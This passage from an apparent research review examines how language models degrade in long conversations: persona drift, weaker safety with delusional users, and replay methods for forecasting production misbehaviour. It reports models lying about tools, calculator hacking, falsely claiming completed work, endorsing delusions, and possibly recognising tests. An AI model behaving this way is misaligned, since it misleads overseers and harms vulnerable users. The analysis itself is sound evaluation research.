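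Aptitude fell by 16% on average from the single-turn to the multi-turn condition, while unreliability rose by 112%. In the multi-turn condition, scores on a typical instruction differed by about 50 points between good and bad runs. Most of the models could still find the right answer, but much less reliably.

The division partly reflects the choice of measure. On a task that a model either passes or fails, the 90th percentile of ten runs is still 100 if only two succeed, so a model that went from ten successes to two would show no loss of aptitude. The 16% figure is good evidence that the models could still sometimes solve most of the problems, but it does not show that the damage was mild.

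Random word sampling accounts for only part of the inconsistency. With randomness at its lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 on complete instructions, but stayed at around 30 points in the multi-turn condition, even when the simulated user had the same setting. Laban and colleagues attribute this to small early differences that grow as each reply shapes the next message. One run per multi-turn test case is therefore a poor measure of what will happen across many similar conversations in production.

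### Newer models and a dispute about the cause

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two later models in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They used the four tasks that have a right answer and revealed the pieces in a fixed logical order, so that a confusing order could not explain a drop in performance.

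| Model | Complete instruction | Pieces over several turns | Pieces rewritten by a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper reports a score of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with complete instructions, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. Measured from that average, GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its score, compared with 38% for the older GPT-4o-mini and 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. These models therefore still had the problem. However, this is a single rerun and does not establish how models released since then behave.

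Liu and colleagues dispute that the models are at fault. They argue that a good reply requires the model to work out what the user wants and then do it, and that only the first step fails. Training for helpfulness encourages a model to guess what a typical user would want instead of asking. The simulated user never corrects a wrong guess and just supplies the next detail, which the model treats as approval. A real user would often object, so the experiment may exaggerate the loss. Laban and colleagues expect the experiment to understate the loss, because real users also misunderstand, change direction and leave out information altogether. Neither paper has data from real users to settle this.

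Liu and colleagues argue that even a larger model couldn't identify the user's intention, because the context lacks the necessary information. That is true after the first message, but it is hard to reconcile with the experiment by the last turn, when the user has supplied every piece. Given the same pieces in a single list, models achieve nearly full performance. Liu and colleagues also describe the degradation as a constant 60% or so across models, but in Laban and colleagues' results, models keep roughly that share of their score.

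The researchers' remedy is better supported than their theory. A "mediator", another language model, rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes it to the assistant. It follows general rules that a model derived from a few failed conversations and the corresponding complete instructions. This recovered 20 to 24 points, as the table shows. A memory tool that retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 3 points, so forgetting is probably not the main problem.

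The mediator's success doesn't prove that misread intentions are the cause, because the assistant also no longer sees its own earlier answers when it gets the rewritten request. One of the derived rules is that the mediator should ignore what the AI said. The gain could come from a clearer request, the removal of old mistakes, or both.

### The model's own earlier answers

Laban and colleagues' results allow a partial separation. In an additional condition, the user revealed the pieces one by one and then restated all of them in a final message. The last message then contained everything the model needed, as in the bulleted list, but the model's earlier answers were still in the context. Averaged over four tasks, the scores were:

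| Model | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns | Pieces over several turns, then restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

Restating the pieces in a final message recovered about half of the loss. That half probably occurred because the information was scattered, although the final message also gave the model one more attempt. The other half, 14 points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o-mini, remained even though the complete request was at the end of the context.

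Something in the history must account for it, and the model's own answers are a more plausible cause than token count. Token count is an unlikely explanation because these conversations are short, and most of the damage in the padding experiment began at tens of thousands of tokens. Laban and colleagues conclude from their transcripts that models offer complete solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and later build on these solutions instead of starting again. Longer replies tend to contain more such assumptions.

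A cleaner experiment would delete the model's replies and keep the user's messages in separate turns, but none of the paper's five kinds of conversation does this. The effect of earlier replies also matters when a long test conversation replays another model's replies, because those contain different mistakes from the ones the tested model would have made.

### Hours and days between messages

A conversation can also span a long time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,864 conversations, written largely with GPT-4o, in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that depends on the result. Each conversation has three versions with the same words but a different gap before the last message. The gaps are around three seconds, three minutes and three hours for a stock price, and around three minutes, three days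 and three months for a regulation. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should look the information up again or answer directly.

The researchers tested 18 models on the 3,016 versions where the judges clearly agreed. They averaged accuracy on cases that need a new lookup and accuracy on cases that don't, so guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored only slightly above 55%, as expected, because the three versions then look the same to the model. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%. Most models made more lookups when they saw timestamps, whether or not one was needed. A timestamp appeared in the Qwen3 models' written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

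Models also looked things up more often in longer conversations. Longer conversations might simply have had longer gaps, so Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis within two groups, one with gaps of about three minutes and one with gaps of about three days. The increase appeared in both. They suggest that models treat the number of turns as a sign that information is out of date. (Their "turns" appear to be single messages, with seven or fewer in the short conversations and thirteen or more in the long ones.)

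The effect of the gap is well identified, because the researchers assigned it and kept the words constant. The effect of turn count is less certain, because the long conversations were not extensions of the short ones and may have contained more requests that would invite a lookup in a conversation of any length.

Without timestamps, a model receives the same input whether the user replies after three seconds or three months. The delay therefore cannot change the model's behaviour, although it can make the answer wrong. A tester who replays production conversations with the delays removed or shortened may find fewer outdated answers than users did, even if the number of turns and tokens is the same.

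### What a single length variable hides

An analyst who describes each conversation by one number, such as its total tokens, assumes that a given increase has roughly the same effect everywhere. That assumption can be misleading. In the padding experiment, the average refusal rate for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast would be 42.5% without padding and, if Grok's rate had halved, 40% at 200,000 tokens. Length would seem to have almost no effect on refusals, even though GPT-4.1-nano's rate had risen eightfold and Grok's had fallen by half.

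A linear fit can also hide the shape of an effect. When users reveal their requirements gradually, much of the loss in performance appears between one turn and two. Grok 4 Fast lost much of its ability between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. A single slope would spread each of these drops over the whole range and give wrong estimates for both short and long conversations.

Tests and production conversations can differ greatly even when they have the same number of turns. Suppose a developer compares five-turn tests with five-turn production conversations. If each test turn contains a separate subtask, as in the translation experiment, GPT-4o's score should not drop. If production users scatter the requirements of one task over five messages, its score could fall from 93.0 to 59.1, as it did in Laban and colleagues' four tasks. The developer would see a 34-point gap and might suspect that the model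 had recognised the tests and tried harder. To rule out the simpler explanation, that the requirements were scattered, the developer would need to know which messages contain the requirements for the current task and what the model had already answered before it had all of them.

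## Persona drift and weaker safety behaviour late in conversations

Developers train a chat model to act as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant that turns down dangerous requests and doesn't pretend to be human. Persona drift is the model's gradual movement away from that character during a conversation. Like other long-context degradation, it can be mistaken for evaluation awareness when tests are shorter than real conversations.

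Measuring drift requires a reference point. Some researchers have a language model grade how assistant-like each reply is, and others compare the tested model's word probabilities with those of another model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant persona inside the model.

### Finding the assistant persona in a model's activations

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Lu and colleagues recorded activations in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each character, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. Another language model checked whether the replies fitted the role, and the researchers dropped characters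 with too few convincing replies. They then averaged the activations over each character's remaining replies to get one vector per character. They computed a vector for the default assistant from the same questions, with either a neutral system prompt or none.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

*v* = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the character vectors).

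The researchers place a later reply on this axis by averaging the activations over its tokens and measuring how far the result lies in the direction of *v*. The higher the value, the more the model's internal state resembles its state as the default assistant rather than its state during role-play.

Two checks suggest that the axis captures something real. First, the characters differed most along a direction similar to *v*, with consultants and reviewers near one end and ghosts and bards near the other. Second, Lu and colleagues pushed the activations along the axis while the models were writing. Pushing them towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers to prompts that asked the model to play a villain. Pushing them the other way made Qwen, for example, invent a birthplace and years of professional experience.

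### Topic and length together

Lu and colleagues then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users. In conversations about coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the normal range for the assistant. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved far towards the other end. This held for all three tested models and all three simulated users.

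The effect of length therefore depends on the topic, and conversations matched only by length can still have very different misbehaviour rates. For example, a model might misbehave in 0.1% of replies to coding questions at any turn, while in emotional conversations its rate starts at 0.1% and reaches 2.1% by turn 15. Suppose 30% of production conversations at turn 15 are emotional, compared with 5% of test conversations, and the rest are about coding. The overall rate at that turn is then 0.7% in production and 0.2% in testing, a 3.5-fold difference between conversations of the same length.

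Even within a topic, the model may drift because of changes in the user's messages rather than the number of turns. Lu and colleagues tried to predict each reply's position on the axis from the preceding user message. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message. The analysis appears to pool all four subjects, so part of the high figure may reflect the difference between coding questions and emotional ones. Still, a model could be far from the assistant persona at turn 15 mainly because the user is writing more emotional messages by then.

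Further turns can also bring a model back towards its assistant persona, so risk does not always rise with each turn. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant range, and in half of the runs it refused to help obtain a fake passport.

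### From drift to harm

Leaving the assistant persona isn't necessarily harmful, since a user may ask for a story told by a ghost. Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The role also mattered, since models gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles lie about equally far from the assistant. Every conversation had only two turns, so the experiment links harm to persona but doesn't test the effect of length.

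Case studies with longer conversations support the same conclusion. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and finally spoke of leaving the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea. Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages, but whenever the activations fell below a threshold τ on the axis, they added just enough of *v* to bring them back to τ. The model then recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. As the user's words and the number of turns hadn't changed, the persona probably contributed to the original reply. But the intervention also changed Llama's earlier replies, so its last reply followed a different conversation history.

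All of these users were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier model. The average at each turn also covers only the conversations that lasted that long, so the selection problem described earlier for chat logs could arise here too.

### Long coding sessions

A model's persona may be less stable in coding sessions than those 15-turn conversations suggest. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from users of the programming agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, each with 28 to 2,484 user turns. They copied a session at a chosen point and added a question to the copy that was unrelated to the work, such as which programming language the model likes best. A judge model scored the answer from 0 to 3, with high scores for the usual reserve of an assistant ("I don't have preferences"). The researchers then discarded the copy, so the question could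 not influence later measurements.

In the control condition, the same questions came after meaningless filler text that matched the real session in character count and turn structure. The drift score is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session, so length alone can't explain a difference.

In the main comparison, 23 models continued from points in the same session of 1,242 turns. On questions about the model as a programmer, 17 of them scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear change. In a later extension to newer models, the drop was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and near zero for GPT-6. Shuffled or unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be real working material in general rather than the history of one task.

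The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165 points, but the five judges that Ding and colleagues compared disagreed on whether scores fell or rose. Measures that need no judge, such as counts of hedging phrases, support a change in style. But a change such as naming a favourite programming language is not a safety failure, and pushing a model's activations along one persona direction did not reproduce the behavioural scores. Ding and colleagues may therefore have measured a different kind of drift from the one Lu and colleagues measured. They also had most models continue from a transcript that Claude had written, so their results are weak evidence of how those models would drift in their own sessions.

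### Does drift keep growing?

A model's persona and stated beliefs can shift within ten rounds of conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other. Li and colleagues studied personas set in the system prompt and suspected that "attention decay" caused the drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) explains the hypothesis that the system prompt carries less and less weight as the conversation grows. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety.

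Drift that starts early doesn't necessarily keep growing. In the coding sessions, Ding and colleagues found drift at the first of ten evenly spaced points, followed by a mild decline. Compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary, had little effect on drift, with an average change of −0.03 points over 169 compactions.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue more generally that drift levels off. At each turn they compared the word probabilities of a small or mid-sized model with those of GPT-4.1, which was also given the user's original goal. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. In one task, the models had to keep to three bullet points and a formal tone while the user increasingly asked for a more conversational style. In another, they played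 customers of simulated shops and airlines, each with a fixed goal. The divergence fluctuated within a limited range.

To estimate where it settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted the equation

*D*(*t*+1) − *D*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *D*(*t*) + noise,

where *D*(*t*) is the divergence at turn *t*. If *b* is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the expected change is zero at *D* = −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B this equilibrium was 20.4. It fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, so a simple reminder seems to help.

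This is reasonable evidence against runaway drift over short conversations, but it doesn't show what happens over long ones. The bullet-point task lasted eight turns, and none of the tasks measured safety behaviour. A negative *b* can also arise from noise alone, because an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a lower one even if the underlying level is slowly rising. GPT-4.1 was given the same history as the tested model, so drift common to both models would not have shown up.

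Ko and Geiping also found some stability in 20-turn debates in which language models took both sides. They converted each reply into a numerical representation and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started close to those of other models but ended in a region specific to that model. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's final replies was greater than the typical spread of its own. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins". When they repeated selected debates, the replies ended in similar regions, and neutral discussions without assigned sides showed the same pattern. The endpoints are therefore reproducible, although the replies might have moved further after turn 20.

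When different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano moved most. If a tester uses a language model to play the user, late turns will therefore partly reflect that model's habits. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by using three different simulated users.

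Tests of ten or twenty turns can capture most drift when it sets in early and then levels off, but replays of much longer conversations suggest that some kinds of safety behaviour don't follow this pattern.

### Real conversations with delusional users

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used chat histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, linked to their use of chatbots. The full collection contains 391,562 messages, and GPT-4o wrote about nine in ten of the chatbot messages. The researchers cut the conversations into windows of up to 20 messages, or about ten turns, and selected 589 that clearly showed at least one of 16 behaviours. Most of these behaviours are harmful, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic interest, but two are protective: discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence.

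Each user message in a window was replayed to the tested model, always with the original transcript as the history. GPT-5.1 then scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how strongly it showed the behaviour in question, and the score was converted to a yes or no using a cutoff set for each behaviour.

Moore and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation placed before the window. They kept the user message that the model had to answer and the exchange immediately before it the same. Changes in the replies therefore couldn't come from differences in the latest message, which had predicted much of the models' position in the study by Lu and colleagues.

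The rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 additional messages (about 175 turns). The summary that gives these figures doesn't name the model, but the starting value matches GPT-5.4's result in the main test. A failure means that the judge didn't find enough discouragement in the reply, not that the model encouraged self-harm, which GPT-5.4 never did in the main test.

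### Separating depth from earlier replies

A longer history also contains more of the original chatbot's replies, and the tested model might simply imitate them. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) finds that a behaviour tends to persist in later turns once a model has shown it. Moore and colleagues tried to separate such imitation from context depth with a regression for each category of behaviour:

*y* = α + β₁ × (*N* / 100) + β₂ × (*p* / 0.1) + error.

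Here *y* is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, *N* is the number of added messages, and *p* is the share of earlier chatbot replies that show the same behaviour. The coefficient β₁ estimates the effect of 100 more messages (about 50 turns) with *p* held constant.

| Category | GPT-5.4's rate without added messages | Estimated change per 100 added messages |
|---|---|---|
| Relational, such as declaring romantic interest | 11.1% | about +6 points |
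| Delusional, such as claiming to be sentient | 15.6% | about +4 points |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | 63.2% | about −4 points |
| Sycophantic, such as exaggerating the importance of the user's ideas | about 21% | no clear effect |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | under 1% | no clear effect |

The estimate for discouraging harm would imply a drop of about 14 points over 350 messages, which is broadly consistent with the 11-point change for self-harm. The lack of a detected effect on facilitating harm is only weak evidence that there is none, because GPT-5.4 facilitated harm so rarely that even a doubling of the rate would be hard to detect in a sample of this size.

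Moore and colleagues conclude that conversation depth has an effect beyond that of the content accumulated in earlier replies. The regression only partly supports this, because it controls for the share of earlier replies with a given kind of content, not their number. If 20% of the earlier replies endorse a delusion, a history with ten replies contains two examples, while one with 185 contains 37. The regression treats these histories as equal, although the longer one gives the model far more examples to imitate. It also does not control for what the user wrote. The added messages may describe the delusion in more detail or build up a fictional world in which the model's romantic reply seems to fit. Qwen3.5-397B often justified romantic replies in its written reasoning by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing.

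Imitation can also make a long conversation safer. Among the behaviours studied in *Old Habits Die Hard*, refusal had the strongest tendency to persist. A model that refuses early may therefore be more likely to refuse at turn 40, but this may not hold for a model given another chatbot's compliant replies. In DelusionEval, the earlier replies came from chatbots that had often behaved badly, so the depth effect may not apply to a model that wrote all the earlier replies itself.

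The subject of the conversation history also affects how safely models behave. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares conversations with delusional users to matched conversations with users who were distressed but not delusional. When open-source models validated the user, 73% to 81% of those replies were unsafe in the delusional conversations, compared with 28% to 38% in the others. But with mildly distressed users, delusional content made the models more likely to intervene.

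Models do not necessarily get steadily better or worse as a conversation goes on. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) simulated a user who slowly becomes psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 soon treated ambiguous experiences as a clinical matter and recommended ending the conversation. Gemini recognised the problem step by step, while the other models moved back and forth between stages of recognition. A linear trend over turn count would fit some of these models' behaviour poorly.

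### How far the DelusionEval result reaches

The 30.0% and 41.1% failure rates come from different sets of items. At each depth, Moore and colleagues kept only the items with enough earlier messages, so windows near the start of a conversation dropped out of the deeper tests but stayed in the baseline. This alone could produce a rise, even if the added context had no effect. If half the items came from long conversations with a failure rate of 41.1% at every depth, and the other half from shorter ones with a rate of 18.9%, the baseline would be 30.0%. At 350 messages only the long conversations would remain, and the rate would be 41.1%.

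There is no evidence that the data look like this, but the two percentages don't rule it out. A simple check is to calculate the baseline using only the items that remain at 350 messages. Moore and colleagues include plots with a constant set of windows for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

The sample is also small for the behaviours with the highest stakes. The windows for discouraging self-harm come from six people and those for discouraging violence from four. Leaving out one participant at a time didn't change the direction of the main differences between models, but this doesn't test the effect of depth.

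The judge is another source of error. Its yes-or-no decisions agreed with human annotators' in 77.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.566 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If its errors were equally common at every depth, they would mostly make differences between depths harder to detect. But the judge also received the preceding messages, so a longer history may have affected its decisions as well as the model's behaviour.

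Moore and colleagues chose the windows because the original replies showed the behaviours. The rates therefore don't measure how often GPT-5.4 would behave this way with an average user, or even with an average delusional user. The selection also favoured windows that a reader can understand without the earlier conversation. This may have made the effect of added context smaller than it would be when the latest message depends heavily on earlier ones.

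A rerun of GPT-4o shows how much selection and setting can matter. GPT-4o had written about 64% of the replies in the selected windows, yet it behaved much better when the researchers tested it on the same histories:

| Category | Original replies | GPT-4o in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Relational | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

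Some improvement was to be expected, because a model's replies vary from run to run and choosing conversations with bad replies selects occasions when the model did worse than usual. Moore and colleagues also point out that the original chatbots may have used system prompts, memories of other conversations or different versions of the model, so they think their test may underestimate the problem in real products.

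GPT-4o may also have recognised the test. To protect privacy, the researchers replaced names with fictional full names, sometimes with professional titles, and they acknowledge that these may have looked odd enough to reveal it.

### OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs when it answers later requests in situations involving suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A question that seems harmless by itself may require caution if the user spoke of wanting to hurt someone twenty turns earlier.

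Warning signs may also appear in an earlier conversation. OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" for such cases. A specialised model writes these short, factual notes about earlier safety-relevant context. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult cases it designed to resemble high-risk situations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the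 summaries.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge because OpenAI gives no starting rates. If the 50% is relative, it could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving four in ten unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving one in ten. OpenAI also reports no results for short conversations with comparable requests, so the figures don't show whether ChatGPT was less safe in long conversations before the change or how much of any difference remains.

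These tests measure something different from resistance to drift, because the earlier messages in OpenAI's scenarios contain the information that the model needs to respond safely. In DelusionEval, by contrast, additional history made GPT-5.4 less protective. Shortening production conversations to the length of the tests may therefore remove the reason for caution. With safety summaries, ChatGPT's reply may also depend on a warning sign in another conversation, which a replay of only the current conversation would omit.

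## Building test conversations as long as real ones

If tests are shorter than production conversations, a developer can build longer tests. Someone then has to write the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies, and who writes them determines what the test can measure.

| Construction | Who writes the user messages | Who writes the earlier replies | Does the user react to the tested model? |
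|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | a real user | an earlier model | no |
| Script | the tester, in advance | the tested model | no |
| Simulated user | another language model | the tested model | yes |

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) compares similar options for testing assistants that call software functions. A simulated user makes its own mistakes, which can obscure the tested model's performance. A script penalises a model for leaving the expected path. A fixed history lets testers examine one reply in isolation. *CONFETTI* uses fixed histories, with both sides of the conversation written by people.

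### Replaying real conversations

In Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's replay method, Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent conversations with a deployed model. They replay each conversation up to that message and have the new model reply, in an environment that resembles production. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before. For each kind, the researchers fix the instructions of a grading model, which judges only the new reply. The share of replies that show the behaviour is their forecast. After release, they apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

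Every user message is equally likely to be selected, so the prefixes have the same mix of lengths as production traffic, and the tester doesn't have to choose a target length. Taking only the last message of each conversation would distort that mix and over-represent the moments just before users leave. In the earlier example of 90 conversations with 2 turns and 10 with 60, every prefix would end at turn 2 or turn 60.

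However, the new model writes only one reply per prefix. At turn 50, the history contains 49 replies from its predecessor, so the test measures how the new model takes over a long conversation. In production, the new model would have written those 49 replies itself.

Rare behaviour in long conversations is also hard to detect. According to OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If 0.5% of messages come after turn 100, a behaviour that occurs only in those messages would have to affect at least 1 in 1,000 of them to reach that limit.

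### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using 20 categories of misbehaviour for each model. The correlation between forecast and production rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5.

This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any method that gets their rough order right will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and production, but using the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, as the forecast gives about 0.87.

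The researchers had registered a formal comparison with this simple baseline. For each category, they scored a predicted rate *p* against the observed rate *q* with the penalty

−[*q* × ln *p* + (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *p*)],

which is lowest on average when the prediction is correct. Deployment Simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The result therefore gives no support to the hypothesis that it beats the previous model's rates overall (*p* = 0.66).

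The following rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The penalty weights common behaviours most heavily, so a few categories largely decided the result. The forecasts' gain over the baseline on lying about tools roughly cancelled their loss on fabricated facts. Most of the remaining disadvantage came from the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, but even without it the forecasts would have been slightly worse than the baseline.

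The method had a smaller error than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 others. For disallowed content over three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes, while OpenAI's existing test, which used prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, predicted 7. This is useful to a developer who wants to know which behaviours might get worse in a new model, although nobody knows before release which categories will change.

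Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the pipeline and registered new forecasts after release but before looking at the production results. After seeing those results, they also corrected errors in two of the baselines.

### Separating the environment from the prefixes

The two further comparisons by Williams and colleagues, described at the start, split each forecast error into two factors:

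forecast / production rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes / rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes / production rate).

The prefix error is the ratio between the two replayed rates, and the environment error is the ratio between the replayed rate and the production rate. If one is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel.

The prefix error was at most about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight (21 / 2.5) in the calculator-hacking forecast error. Longer or more recent conversations would not have corrected most of that error.

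The prefix error also gives a rough idea of how much the results change when another model wrote the history. GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies in one set of prefixes and GPT-5.4 wrote them in the other, so a strong effect of authorship should have appeared in the comparison, unless changes in the users' messages hid it. But the comparison pools prefixes of all lengths. If 2% of prefixes were very long and the forecast for those was ten times too low, the true overall rate would be only 18% higher than the forecast, assuming the same forecast rate at every length. The largest prefix error could therefore remain small even if the method failed badly at turn 50. A developer could check this by repeating the comparison with only the long prefixes.

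### Replaying public conversations

Researchers without access to OpenAI's traffic can instead replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply to each conversation in their WildChat sample. The rates predicted from these replies had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate.

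Replaying old conversations with a newer model can reveal faults that do not appear in them. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often in these replays as it had in production, even though the histories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have completed work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme errors may dominate this figure, because the average error in the same post is only 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, six of which are agent-related. WildChat's conversations are mostly short, but they also largely lack tools and multi-step work, so the larger errors can't be attributed to length alone. Adding turns of ordinary chat would probably not remove them.

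Conversation length may affect the ranking of models less than it affects their measured rates of misaligned behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, which uses synthetic multi-turn conversations, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mainly reflect general quality, such as how often a model invents facts or refuses needlessly. In that case the agreement is weak evidence of how the models behave late in a conversation.

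### What an off-policy history hides and adds

A test with an off-policy history, in which the tested model did not write the earlier assistant turns, cannot show how that model's own mistakes accumulate. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, for instance, models answered too early and then built on the wrong answer.

Suppose a model errs in 2% of its replies as long as the history contains no errors, and in 20% once it contains at least one. By turn 20, the model has written 19 replies, and the chance that at least one was wrong is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 32%. Its expected error rate at turn 20 is therefore

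0.68 × 2% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 7.7%.

If a tester replays flawless histories, the measured rate is 2%. If the histories come from an older model that has a 4% chance per turn of making its first error, 54% of them contain an error by turn 20, and the measured rate is 11.7%. Depending on who wrote the history, the same model's measured rate can therefore be just over a quarter of its true rate or one and a half times its true rate. DelusionEval's histories contain many harmful replies, so it may make a model look worse than it is.

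A model can also imitate good replies from earlier in the conversation. In *CONFETTI*, Alkhouli and colleagues had annotators play both the user and the assistant in 109 conversations about tasks such as booking travel or tracking software faults. The tested model received the history up to a certain point and had to produce the next function call. Llama 3.1 405B appeared to do better in longer conversations, and the researchers suggest that it learned from the correct calls in the history. In production, the history would contain those calls only if the model had made them itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large did well up to ten user turns but then tended to get worse. Only 25 of the 313 test cases in this analysis had more than ten user turns, so neither trend is certain.

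Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Audio MultiChallenge*, report similar signs of imitation in 452 spoken conversations of three to eight turns. Reviewers had checked the earlier assistant replies for errors. The tested models did about equally well at every turn count, and they followed earlier instructions as well or better when the user had spoken for longer. Gosai and colleagues think the models copied earlier replies in which the assistant had already obeyed the instructions.

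The collection method could also have hidden an effect of length. Contributors talked to an audio model, tried to make it fail and stopped once they succeeded. In an eight-turn conversation, the model therefore took more turns to fail than in a three-turn one, and the final question may be harder or easier as a result.

Some pass rates still fell when the history was clean. In tasks that test whether a model contradicts itself, the average fell from 33.3% when the user had spoken for up to a minute to 20.0% at three to five minutes.

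*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure the influence of earlier replies. It builds on the experiment by Laban and colleagues, in which users revealed a task piece by piece. The researchers take completed conversations and alter the assistant's replies, leaving the user messages unchanged. A control of equal length helps distinguish the effect of the replies' content from that of the amount of text. The design deliberately excludes any harm a bad reply would do by changing how a real user responds.

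### Scripted user messages

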